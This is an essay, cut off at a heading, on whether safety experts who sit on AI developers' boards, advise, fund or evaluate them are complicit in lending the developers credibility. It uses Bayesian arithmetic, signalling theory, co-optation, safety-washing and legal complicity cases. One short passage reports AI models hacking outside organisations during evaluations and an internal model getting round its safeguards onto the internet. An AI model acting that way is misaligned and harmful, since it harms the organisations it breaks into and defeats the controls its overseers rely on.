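# Complicity through legitimation: when safety experts lend credibility to AI developers

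## What it means for a safety expert to lend credibility to an AI developer

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that already had significant funding. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than the money.

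People known for worrying about AI now sit on developers' boards, advise them, test their models, praise them and fund them, usually in the hope of making them more careful. Their involvement may also persuade others that a developer is already careful. Complicity through legitimation is the charge that, if the developer isn't careful and its technology endangers people who never agreed to the risk, these experts are partly responsible.

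To legitimate an organisation here means to make it appear acceptable or responsible to others by associating with it. Nobody has to lie, and the appearance may be accurate. Reputational cover is the protection the organisation gains from the association, whether from criticism, from regulation, or from the loss of recruits who would otherwise have stayed away. An expert can legitimate a developer without providing cover, for example by vouching for one that nobody was criticising. Critics speak of safety-washing when the developer ends up looking more careful than it is.

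Complicity means being answerable for one's part in a wrong that someone else commits. Whoever commits the wrong is the principal, and the accomplice takes part through the principal. When a safety expert lends credibility to an AI developer, the developer would be the principal and the expert the accomplice.

Someone can be answerable for contributing to a wrong without being guilty. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that contributing to another's wrongdoing is always wrong in itself but might still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. One of their cases is aid organisations in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by génocidaires. They also hold that a person can be complicit without being to blame. On their account, as Reagle summarises it in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint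 is complicit in the robbery but fully exonerated by the threat. So proving that an expert was complicit would not by itself show that she should have stayed away.

### The forms association takes

An expert who becomes a director gives the developer the most. She contributes her time and judgement (Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week), takes a formal share in decisions, and lets the developer publicly list her as one of the people who run it. OpenAI listed Karnofsky among its directors when it announced new funders a little over two years after its founding. Having a vote also changes what a director might have to answer for. Lepora and Goodin call people co-principals when they adopt a wrongful plan as their own and carry out part of it, and a director who votes for a reckless release looks more like a co-principal than an accomplice.

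An adviser offers judgement without a vote. If the advice stays private, the developer gains knowledge and little else. Hoffman (2017) made this point in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, telling commenters that he would have presumed no large hidden cost if OpenAI had simply asked Karnofsky to come over and talk. But when an advisory post is announced publicly, outsiders learn that someone credible is looking and have to guess how much she sees and whether anyone listens to her.

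Public endorsement takes almost no time and gives the expert no formal say. It can be a signature, a kind word in an interview, or career advice. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours revised its guidance on jobs at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable general systems) in May 2024, after the events of the previous year had made it more worried about them. Its answer in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* was "it's complicated", because it thought working there was a good idea for some people in some roles and a bad one for others. Even advice this hedged can send a developer recruits, and it implies that a conscientious person might reasonably work there.

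An influence-seeking grant is made mainly to gain a say in the recipient's decisions, and only secondarily to support its work. The developer receives money and a visible supporter, and can lend credibility in return. Open Philanthropy hoped that involvement with a leading developer would raise the legitimacy of work on AI risk, which was lower at the time.

Outside evaluators test a model, or review the developer's own account of its risks, and give a verdict. Their organisation's name then appears in the documents that accompany the launch. The developer may learn something about its model, and it can truthfully tell the public that somebody independent has looked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

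Readers rely more on an evaluator's reputation when they can check less of the evidence themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was open about this, but readers who want to know whether its conclusions are right still have to rely largely on its reputation.

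*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that developers use safety work to avoid stricter mandates and to attract idealistic engineers. Anthropic's chief executive agrees that a reputation for responsibility helps with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He thinks this is good, since rivals who lose candidates that way start copying the practice. This is only indirect evidence that safety experts' names attract recruits, because he is discussing practices rather than famous names on a board, but candidates who cannot inspect the practices may well go by the names.

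### Credibility, money, labour and ideas

Lending credibility is easily confused with other ways of helping an AI developer. Funders pay for computing power and salaries, and workers build the product. Ideas can also help, sometimes against the intentions of the people who had them. For example, Nielsen (2025) argues that much well-meant work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

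A rough way to tell material help from legitimation is to imagine the same act done anonymously. The $30 million would have paid the same salaries if the donor had been anonymous, so that part of the grant was material help. A famous safety researcher's letter of praise would be worth almost nothing to the developer without the researcher's name, so nearly all of its value was legitimation.

Most real acts both give a developer practical help and lend it credibility. A respected researcher who joins a developer's safety team does a job there, and the developer can also point to the fact that she took it. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI set off an argument about how much each kind of support mattered. Hoffman reasoned that the grant was only about 3 percent of OpenAI's eventual endowment, so OpenAI must have been getting something other than money, and that the obvious candidate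 was the foundation's public buy-in. Commenters objected that OpenAI's billion dollars consisted of pledges, so the cash may have mattered more than he assumed, and that OpenAI had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so the foundation's name may have mattered less. Hoffman replied that if the cash did matter more, the foundation was scaling up an organisation that he believed increased the risk.

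He wanted readers to remember that either the donation materially expanded OpenAI or it didn't, and that each possibility raises its own moral problem. This distinction is useful, but it leaves out a more mundane possibility, that OpenAI liked Karnofsky's advice and neither the money nor the name mattered much.

The distinction between lending credibility to a dangerous project and paying for or building it matters because everybody recognises that paying and building contribute to the project. The effect of lending one's name is often unclear, and philosophers disagree about whether a person can be complicit without causing anything.

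### Whether developers commit a wrong at all

A person can be an accomplice only if the principal, the one she helps, is doing something wrong. Reagle reports a formula for blame from Lepora and Goodin that multiplies the badness of the principal's act by the size of the accomplice's contribution, so if the act isn't bad, the product is zero however large the contribution. The formula also counts how far the accomplice shares the principal's purposes, but scales that by her responsibility, which depends partly on her knowing that the act is wrong. She can't know this if the act isn't wrong.

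Critics accuse frontier developers of imposing serious risk on people who have not agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver who is stuck at a lifting bridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. A developer about to release a powerful new model is in some ways like the driver, and Häggström thinks the differences mostly make the developer's position worse. No reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe exists. A successful model would do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake. The developer also hasn't asked the people it would put at risk.

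It is hard to specify what asking people for their consent would involve. If each person on Earth held a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and Häggström concedes that informed consent, as medicine understands it, does not carry over. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject, and he observes that we have none of this. His complaint is therefore about the absence of any collective authorisation, which is weaker than the taxi analogy suggests but more defensible. Saunders takes a similar position in *Principles for the AGI Race* without relying on consent, arguing that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

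One reply is that the risk is small, or that developers can make it small. Amodei rejects the comparison to a die with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend on how carefully people build and govern the technology, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Even if careful people could achieve this, the risk today may still be large. Häggström notes that Amodei himself put it at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that a safety lead at Anthropic estimated the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent.

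Others doubt that the catastrophe will happen. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the industry's talk of future dangers to the tobacco companies' calls for more research, treating both as defences against regulation. If he is right, experts who associate with developers and warn of extinction may still be helping them escape accountability, though for different wrongs from the ones the experts worry about.

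The evidence doesn't justify much confidence either way about existential risk from power-seeking AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper, still presents the state of the question by quoting Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which found it hard to be extremely confident that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

"Small" also has no agreed meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to define acceptable risk for frontier systems in a way that connects to actual harms. Developers do have some outside support for the claim that present models pose little risk. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. Relying on such support is partly circular, because the public's grounds for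 thinking that a developer does no wrong then include the word of an expert whose association with that developer is itself in question.

Developers can also grant that the risk is considerable and say that the benefits justify it. Scott Aaronson, whose view Häggström discusses, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continuing with AI. His own is 2 percent, because other things threaten humanity too and AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49 percent (0.98 to the power of 35). This does not refute Aaronson, whose number covers AI development as a whole, but it shows that a developer can take little comfort from the safety of its next model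 alone. Large benefits, even real ones, also answer Saunders's demand better than Häggström's, because they give the public a reason to agree but do not show that it has agreed.

The reply that matters most to safety experts is that several companies can build powerful AI, so a careful one among them might leave everybody safer than if it had never existed. Amodei bases Anthropic's whole strategy on this argument and calls it a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods, shows that responsible practice is possible, and uses competition for talent and customers to get rivals to follow. He admits that the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that the "top" it is pulling them towards is still woefully inadequate.

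The history of the industry gives the objection some weight. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all, OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI arose from distrust of OpenAI. Each newcomer could argue that the race needed a better competitor, but each also intensified the race by joining it. Häggström adds that "if we don't do it, someone else will" explains a behaviour without excusing it. But nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, and the company's published safety work and the imitation by rivals that Amodei describes would count in its favour if they outweighed the acceleration. The reply could be sound for some developers and hopeless for others, so an expert who relies on it needs to know whether it holds for the one she is joining.

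None of these replies settles the matter, so the charge against the expert is uncertain too. She can be complicit only if developers commit some wrong of this kind. Someone who believes that developers wrong nobody can still call her naive or badly used, but not complicit. Imposing serious risk on people who had no say, without adequate justification, would be wrong enough, even if the probability of extinction were low.

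### The situation in late 2026

Some outsiders have already borne such risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and onto the internet. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, which Amodei described as proactive and not a response to any incident. Demand for outside experts grew between those two pauses. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September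 2026, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

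## How an expert's association makes a developer look responsible

The METR employees with desks at Anthropic can see much that outsiders can't. A graduate student choosing an employer, or an aide drafting a bill, has no access to the company's internal systems or release decisions, but can easily find out that people known for worrying about AI agreed to work there. Without that access, the student or aide may treat the experts' choice to associate with the company as evidence about it, reasoning that such people would notice if something were badly wrong and would then stay away.

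It is reasonable to judge a developer by the experts who join it, and most of us pick a surgeon or a mechanic in much the same way. But an expert's choice to join is only informative if the expert would have turned down a less responsible company, and experts join AI companies for reasons that may have little to do with approval.

### How much an acceptance should count

Suppose an audience gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that a certain developer is responsible, and then learns that a well-known safety expert has accepted a seat on its board. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires two further numbers: how likely an expert would be to accept if the developer were responsible, and how likely if it weren't. (All the figures here are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.)

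Say the audience believes that experts accept with probability 0.8 at responsible developers and 0.2 at others. Picture 100 developers like this one. Thirty are responsible, and 24 of those get their expert. Seventy are not responsible, and 14 of those get one anyway. So 38 developers have an expert on the board, and 24 of the 38 are responsible:

P(responsible | expert accepts) = (0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

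The appointment has more than doubled the audience's confidence in the developer. But the audience may be wrong about how experts choose which developers to join. Experts may accept most offers, whichever developer makes them, because a seat is interesting and might do some good. Or they may seek influence where they think it is most needed, and so prefer the developers that worry them.

| How experts really behave | Accept at responsible developers | Accept at others | Justified probability after an acceptance |
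|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly join developers they approve of | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| They accept most offers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| They go where influence is most needed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.21 |

An expert's acceptance is evidence about a developer, and its strength depends only on the ratio between the rates at which experts join responsible and worrying developers. If experts are four times as likely to join a responsible developer, an acceptance should greatly raise the audience's estimate that the developer is responsible. If they are only a third more likely, it should barely change that estimate. If they prefer worrying developers, the appointment should make the audience more worried, just as a doctor's visit suggests that someone in the house is ill.

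Nobody has measured the real rates. An expert who wants influence has some reason to avoid a developer that would ignore her, so her acceptance might be mild evidence that the developer listens, and the middle row of the table may be more accurate than the bottom one. In either case, joining to gain influence is weak evidence that the developer is responsible. The audience's estimate that the developer is responsible rises from 0.30 to 0.63 only if they mistake an attempt to influence the developer for a judgement that it is already responsible. That mistake matters most when someone is close to a decision. A recruit who would join only a developer he thought more likely than not to be responsible would join at 0.63 but not at 0.36.

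Developers can also widen the gap by inviting several experts. Suppose each expert is choosy, accepting invitations from responsible developers with probability 0.8 and from irresponsible ones with probability 0.2, but the developer approaches five and announces whichever one accepts. If the five decide independently, a responsible developer will almost certainly get an acceptance, and an irresponsible one will get one about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). An audience that knew about the five invitations should then raise its estimate that the developer is responsible from 0.30 to only about 0.39. It would learn more if it could see the refusals, since a single refusal from a choosy expert would lower the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.10. But people who turn down a board seat seldom announce it.

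Defenders of association can fairly reply that this arithmetic leaves out any change in the developer. The expert joins in order to change it, and an audience might think better of the developer because it expects her to succeed. In the least favourable row, the justified figure is 0.21. If she has a one in five chance of turning an irresponsible developer into a responsible one, the figure rises to about 0.37, which is above the audience's starting point. To justify 0.63, she would need a better than even chance. Some experts may have believed they had one. But any reform would take months or years, and the developer gains credibility as soon as the association is announced.

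### Why criticism leaves the evidence standing

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) examines a similar problem about universities and controversial speakers. He distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a claim is true, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how people came to believe it. For example, if two friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates each share as £34 while the other gets £36, their disagreement is higher-order evidence. It gives each of them a reason to doubt their own sum, although the menu prices haven't changed. Levy argues that an invitation to speak at a respected venue is also higher-order evidence, because it suggests that the speaker is competent, sincere and worth hearing.

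The strength of the evidence depends on the venue's prestige and on how people think it selects speakers. A man on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner has selected himself, so speaking there adds nothing to his credibility. Levy also mentions *Root Cause*, a documentary claiming that root-canal treatment causes cancer. It gained a little credibility from being on Netflix and Amazon, which choose what they carry, but would have gained none from being on YouTube, where anyone can upload.

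In those examples the host lends credibility to the guest. Safety experts mostly do the reverse and lend credibility to the organisation that invited them. Levy also gives an example of this in a reply to a reader, where he recalls that creationists have sought debates with high-profile scientists so that they could say they had debated them. The creationists gained something from the scientist's attendance even if they didn't win.

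He also argues that higher-order evidence is very hard to rebut. If a university hosts a climate-change sceptic and a scientist in the audience refutes her argument, the invitation is still evidence that the university thought her worth inviting. The same would hold for a director of an AI developer who criticises its safety plan. Her criticism may be excellent first-order evidence about the plan, but people can still infer that she thought the developer worth joining.

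Learning how the invitation came about can weaken the evidence, for example if the speaker had made a big donation to the university or was the dean's cousin. A safety expert could have the same effect by stating publicly that she took the seat because the developer frightened her. Her audience would then know to use the bottom row of the table. Open Philanthropy made a partial statement of this kind when it explained its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Readers of the grant page could tell that influence was part of the purpose, but nobody could learn this just from seeing Karnofsky's name in a list of directors.

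Levy concludes that we have a reason not to create evidence that we know will mislead. His journal article, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, specifies that the evidence is genuine and that the reason to withhold it applies when it would be misleading. This makes the argument easier to apply to climate denial than to AI developers, because an expert deciding whether to join a developer often doesn't know how responsible it is. That uncertainty doesn't remove the worry, though. *Not up for debate*, an April 2026 article, argues that there can be epistemic reasons for denying someone a platform even when the question is unsettled, and reasons against it when the question is settled.

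An expert's refusal to associate with a developer also gives people evidence about that developer. One of Levy's readers objected that people who lose a platform present themselves as dissident truth-tellers. Levy granted the risk, and said that whether being heard or being shunned confers more legitimacy is partly an empirical question whose answer might differ from issue to issue. An AI developer that every safety expert avoided would have trouble recruiting people who worry about AI, but it might have less trouble attracting investors who are impatient with those worries.

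### What the developer gives up

An audience that can't tell why an expert accepted could look at what the developer gave up to have her. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats a signal as costly if the sender stands to lose money, reputation or political standing by going back on its word. Such a signal is credible because a sender who didn't mean it would stand to lose by sending it. Toner was then a director of OpenAI, whose chief executive objected to the report.

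The report describes four ways a signal can be costly. A sender can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs by paying up front for something like a testing facility. It can take on installment costs, which fall due later, as when it agrees to sustained verification of its systems. It can also accept reducible costs, such as investment in AI models that are easier to interpret, which it pays up front but can recover through its later behavior. The typology comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* finds that all four can work when costs are high but only reducible costs work when costs are low.

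A signal stays reliable only if it is harder for fakers to send than for honest senders, a condition that Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* borrows from evolutionary theory. Spending money is not enough to meet it. Office space for an outside evaluator costs a reckless developer the same as a careful one, and both can afford it. A contract that lets the evaluator publish whatever she finds does meet the condition, because a developer with something to hide has more to lose by signing it. Similarly, a reckless chief executive takes a real risk by appointing a director who is likely to object to what he is doing if the board can dismiss him, but hardly any risk if it can only give advice.

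Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions* describes the revenue it might have lost as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible. Amodei has since said that the decision had a clear business cost because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He has an obvious interest in people believing this, but a company merely posing as careful would have been reluctant to lose customers this way. The report describes the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, as a less effective signal of the company's commitment to safety because the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

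Neither of these signals depended on an outsider's name. A developer gives up little by comparison when it associates with an expert, unless it grants her powers that it would rather not see used. The expert's own reputation will suffer if the developer causes a disaster, so she has a reason to choose carefully, and this gives the audience some reason to trust her choice. But an expert who says from the outset that she is joining a dangerous company to restrain it has partly protected her reputation, because if the company behaves badly, she can say that she expected it.

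An expert may also send a signal without meaning to. Even if she only wants a chance to argue with the chief scientist, she will still appear on the company's website. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional, and the full report's executive summary warns that officials may misread signals when they lack the context to assess them.

The signal's meaning can also change over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how AI companies show good intentions, including how easily a company could send a given signal without doing the thing it stands for, and how the signal's meaning shifts once companies have an incentive to send it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* observes that job candidates' signals are credible insofar as they take differing amounts of knowledge and effort to produce, and that generative AI makes them much easier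 to produce. Experts' names could lose their value in a different way, by becoming common. The first safety expert to join a developer's board might have given outsiders a good deal of information. Once every developer has one, an expert on the board no longer distinguishes the careful developers from the rest, although the public may take a while to notice.

### Sharing power and sharing its appearance

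A developer that invites a critic in may be practising what sociologists call *co-optation*. Encyclopedia.com's entry on the term traces it to *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, and describes it as a way of managing opposition. An organisation gives outsiders formal or informal power because of their standing, their specialist knowledge or the threat they could pose to its goals, and faces somewhat less opposition in return.

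Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South and prided itself on working through local people. He distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs to look legitimate publicly brings people into its structure. It shares responsibility for decisions and the appearance of making them, as the Authority did with local farmers' associations. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives in to people strong enough to hurt it and shares actual power with them, usually without saying so publicly. The Authority did this with the region's agricultural colleges and their allies, who came to shape its farm policy.

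Outsiders have trouble judging a developer because, in Selznick's terms, formal co-optation is public by design and informal co-optation is not. A well-known expert may have been given a title and little else, while the person who can actually delay a release may be an employee with no public profile. When a developer announces a new safety council, outsiders therefore learn that it wanted them to know about the council, but not whether the council will have any power.

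Selznick's two categories don't cover every case. A company director has legal powers whatever the chief executive's reason for appointing her, so an expert given a board seat for show could constrain the developer by using them. Both sides of a co-optation can also be sincere. The Authority's managers seem to have believed in grass-roots democracy, and the people they brought in seem to have thought they were being useful.

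### Safety-washing, with and without intent

Sometimes all of this leaves the public with a false picture. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay that first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines safety-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing, as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this isn't so. In one of the essay's examples, an AI company starts or expands a safety team and features the team and conversations with safety-oriented people in media about its work, but gives the team little power.

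Much of the essay reads as though safety-washing requires an intention to deceive, since it describes a company that finds real safety expensive and therefore wants to overstate its efforts. But a footnote cites a *Forbes* classification that sorts people who "wash" AI ethics into four groups. Some do it out of ignorance, some start with good motives that stretch or slip, some spin the truth, and some lie brazenly. On that view, a company could safety-wash while believing its own publicity.

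The term "safety-washing" is more helpful here if it covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. A recruit who joins a reckless developer by mistake is in the same position whether its managers were lying or merely optimistic. If the term required intent, it would also be nearly impossible to say that a safety expert had contributed to safety-washing, because hardly any of them intend to deceive anyone. People who prefer the narrower usage do have a point, since "washing" sounds like an accusation, and a company that honestly overrated its safety team deserves a different response from one that set one up for show. Whether an expert is to blame for contributing is a separate question, and her intentions may matter a great deal to the answer.

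The essay lists several harms. People working on the problem become confused about what matters, others support or work for harmful companies without knowing it, and the public feels safer than it should. A company that can get a good reputation without earning it also has less reason to become safer. This last harm also affects the company's imitators, because a company that pays for real precautions gets no more credit than one that pays for good publicity.

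### Recruits, donors, customers and legislators

No published experiment appears to have measured how a safety expert's endorsement affects people's trust in an AI developer, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether news of outside experts or audits raises trust in AI companies. It wouldn't be hard to describe the same developer to two random groups of voters or computer science students, mention the expert to only one group, and ask both whether they would support a licensing law or apply for a job. The existing evidence is indirect and varies a good deal with the audience.

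For recruits and donors, an expert's association with a developer consists mostly of testimony. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how thought leaders in the safety community recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic, and allied billionaires invested, after a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company. The post criticizes such support for continuing after Anthropic turned to commercial products for Amazon and the military. If this is right, the community's approval brought the company staff and money. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI got roughly the same from the 2017 grant. But the post doesn't show how many engineers would have applied anyway. Many of them knew the founders' work, and some may have known the founders, so they were better able than most audiences to judge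 for themselves.

Customers may be the hardest to impress. *Beware safety-washing* quotes a *Vox* article about a survey by C.O.nxt, a food marketing firm, in which over half of consumers said that claims about animal welfare and naturalness on packages of meat, dairy and eggs made them more likely to buy. But shoppers often act on their principles less than they say they do in surveys. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, wrote for the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that some evidence shows consumers to be sensitive to price and not very interested in corporate responsibility. He suggested that companies might instead regulate themselves to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary.

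He and two colleagues tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), the best available evidence that cover can change what people demand of an industry. They ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists (reached with help from the National Audubon Society, a conservation organisation) and government officials. Companies' participation in relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation, even the activists and officials, who might have been expected to see through it.

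The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the voluntary effort. If something similar holds for AI, a single developer with a famous adviser may do less to discourage legislation than an industry whose leading companies all have outside evaluators. The White House Accord is a step towards such an industry. An expert who considers only how her own name helps one developer could then underestimate her contribution to the overall effect, though that contribution might be tiny.

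This result may not carry over to AI developers. The companies in the experiments were restraining their own conduct, or said they were, whereas a developer that appoints a safety expert hasn't necessarily restrained anything, so people might find the appointment less reassuring. They might also find it more reassuring, because the expert comes from outside, while a voluntary programme is the company's own word about itself. Environmental regulation is also a familiar subject, whereas many voters have not yet formed a view about AI regulation that could be weakened.

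Discouraging regulation isn't always harmful. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which discusses work by Malhotra and his colleagues, notes that letting companies regulate themselves can save on transaction costs, though the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on the companies making a genuine effort. So if an expert's presence leads a developer to take precautions as good as those a law would have required, a legislator who drops the law may have lost little. If the developer offers only the expert's name, the legislator has dropped the law without getting comparable precautions in return.

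Tobacco companies deliberately sought this kind of cover. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They promised to fund research into smoking and health, led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" and advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the cigarette business. They chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. Twenty years later Alexander Spears, a research executive at the cigarette maker Lorillard, wrote in an internal memo that the industry had selected its joint research programmes for purposes such as public relations, political relations and its position in litigation, rather than for specific scientific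 goals.

These documents show what the companies wanted from scientists. They don't establish how many smokers kept smoking because of Little, and the cigarette makers were also advertising heavily at the time. Little publicly doubted that the case against cigarettes had been proved, whereas a typical safety expert on an AI developer's board says that the technology could be catastrophic. Her presence may persuade people that a dangerous technology is in good hands, though it can hardly persuade them that it is harmless. Someone who already believes that AI is dangerous may find that reassurance more attractive than a denial of the danger.

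## Whether a person can be complicit without causing anything

It is hard to tell how much a safety expert's name has helped an AI developer, just as nobody knows how many smokers Clarence Cook Little reassured. The developer might have hired the same engineers and avoided the same laws without her. If an accomplice must make a difference to the wrong, the charge against the expert may fail for lack of evidence, however reckless the developer is.

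Two legal philosophers disagree on this question. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that a person can be an accomplice without making any difference to what the principal does. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices do make a difference, through the principal. Both discuss ordinary criminals at length, but Kutz's main example is a group of government lawyers who gave political cover to torture, which is much closer to what critics accuse safety experts of doing.

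### Help that changes nothing

In English and American law, a person can become an accomplice by helping or encouraging the principal, and almost anything can count as help or encouragement. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) lists rulings under which someone is guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he takes cash from a till, and of making bootleg liquor for bringing the distiller a midday meal so that he can keep working, even though the distiller could presumably have kept working without it.

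Kutz thinks superfluous help of this sort is enough for complicity. On his account, an accomplice must do something that could have helped or encouraged the principal, and do it in the right state of mind. When he wrote, American courts mostly required her to want the crime to succeed, while in Britain and the Commonwealth, knowing that her act would tend to help could be enough.

Kutz discusses Larkin v Police, a 1987 New Zealand case. Larkin overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, he decided to stand watch outside, without telling them, and shout if the police came. Somebody else shouted "Cops!" first, and Larkin ran. The court found that the burglary was already over when he arrived, so it convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz imagines instead that Larkin was on the street during the burglary, but that a confederate shouted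 a split second before he could. In that version, Larkin has no effect on the burglary, and the burglars don't know he is there. Kutz would still call him an accomplice, because he intended to help and stood ready to do so.

One could object that Larkin did change the burglary, since a burglary with him outside is a different event from one without him. Kutz replies that giving a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of his green one also changes the description of the murder, but has no bearing on the killing.

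Kutz's other main case concerns an Alabama judge named Tally. In 1894 Tally's brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, set out to kill Ross, who had seduced their sister. Tally learned that someone was sending Ross a telegram to warn him, and wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it. The Skeltons killed Ross. Nobody could prove that he would have escaped if the warning had reached him, but the court held that Tally was guilty if he had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". Kutz agrees with the verdict but denies that it rests on causation. He says Tally contributed causally only if the Skeltons would not have killed Ross without his help, and as far as anyone knows they would have.

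He then works through variations in which Tally acts the same way and only his luck changes. The Model Penal Code in the table is a model statute, which a minority of American states follow on this point.

| What happens | Traditional common law | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tally's wire stops the warning and the Skeltons kill Ross | Guilty of murder | Guilty of murder |
| Tally's wire stops the warning but a Skelton shoots and misses | Guilty of attempted murder | Guilty of attempted murder |
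| A break in the line stops Tally's wire, and the Skeltons kill Ross anyway | Not guilty | Guilty of murder |
| A break in the line stops Tally's wire, and Ross leaves town in time | Not guilty | Guilty of attempted murder |
| Tally's wire arrives moments after the Skeltons shoot Ross | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Since Tally tries equally hard every time, Kutz doesn't think a broken line should decide whether he is an accomplice, and would even leave room for liability when the wire arrives too late. This is persuasive about how much to blame Tally, but less so about what to blame him for. When the line breaks, Tally has done something terrible by trying to help kill Ross, but the Skeltons kill Ross without his help.

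Kutz still uses causation to explain why lawmakers forbid helping and encouraging crimes: acts of those types tend to make crimes more likely. But once the law forbids them, he argues, a court can convict someone for such an act without showing that it made the particular crime more likely.

Encouragement, unlike help, has to reach the principal. Nobody becomes an accomplice by shouting "shoot him!" at a deaf man. But on Kutz's reading of the law, encouragement doesn't have to persuade the principal. The person shouting is an accomplice even if the principal has already made up his mind, or distrusts the person so much that the shout discourages him.

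In Wilcox v Jeffery (1951), an English court came close to holding a man complicit in an offence he did nothing to cause. The American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins had permission to enter Britain on condition that he didn't work there, but he played a concert in London anyway. Wilcox, who owned a jazz magazine, attended the concert and then praised it in print, and the court upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting Hawkins's offence. Hawkins would surely have played without Wilcox in the audience. The article appeared after the concert and so could not have encouraged it, although it was evidence of Wilcox's attitude in attending. Kaiserman counts this among the cases in which the law treats a trivial part in a crime like the crime itself.

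### The torture memoranda

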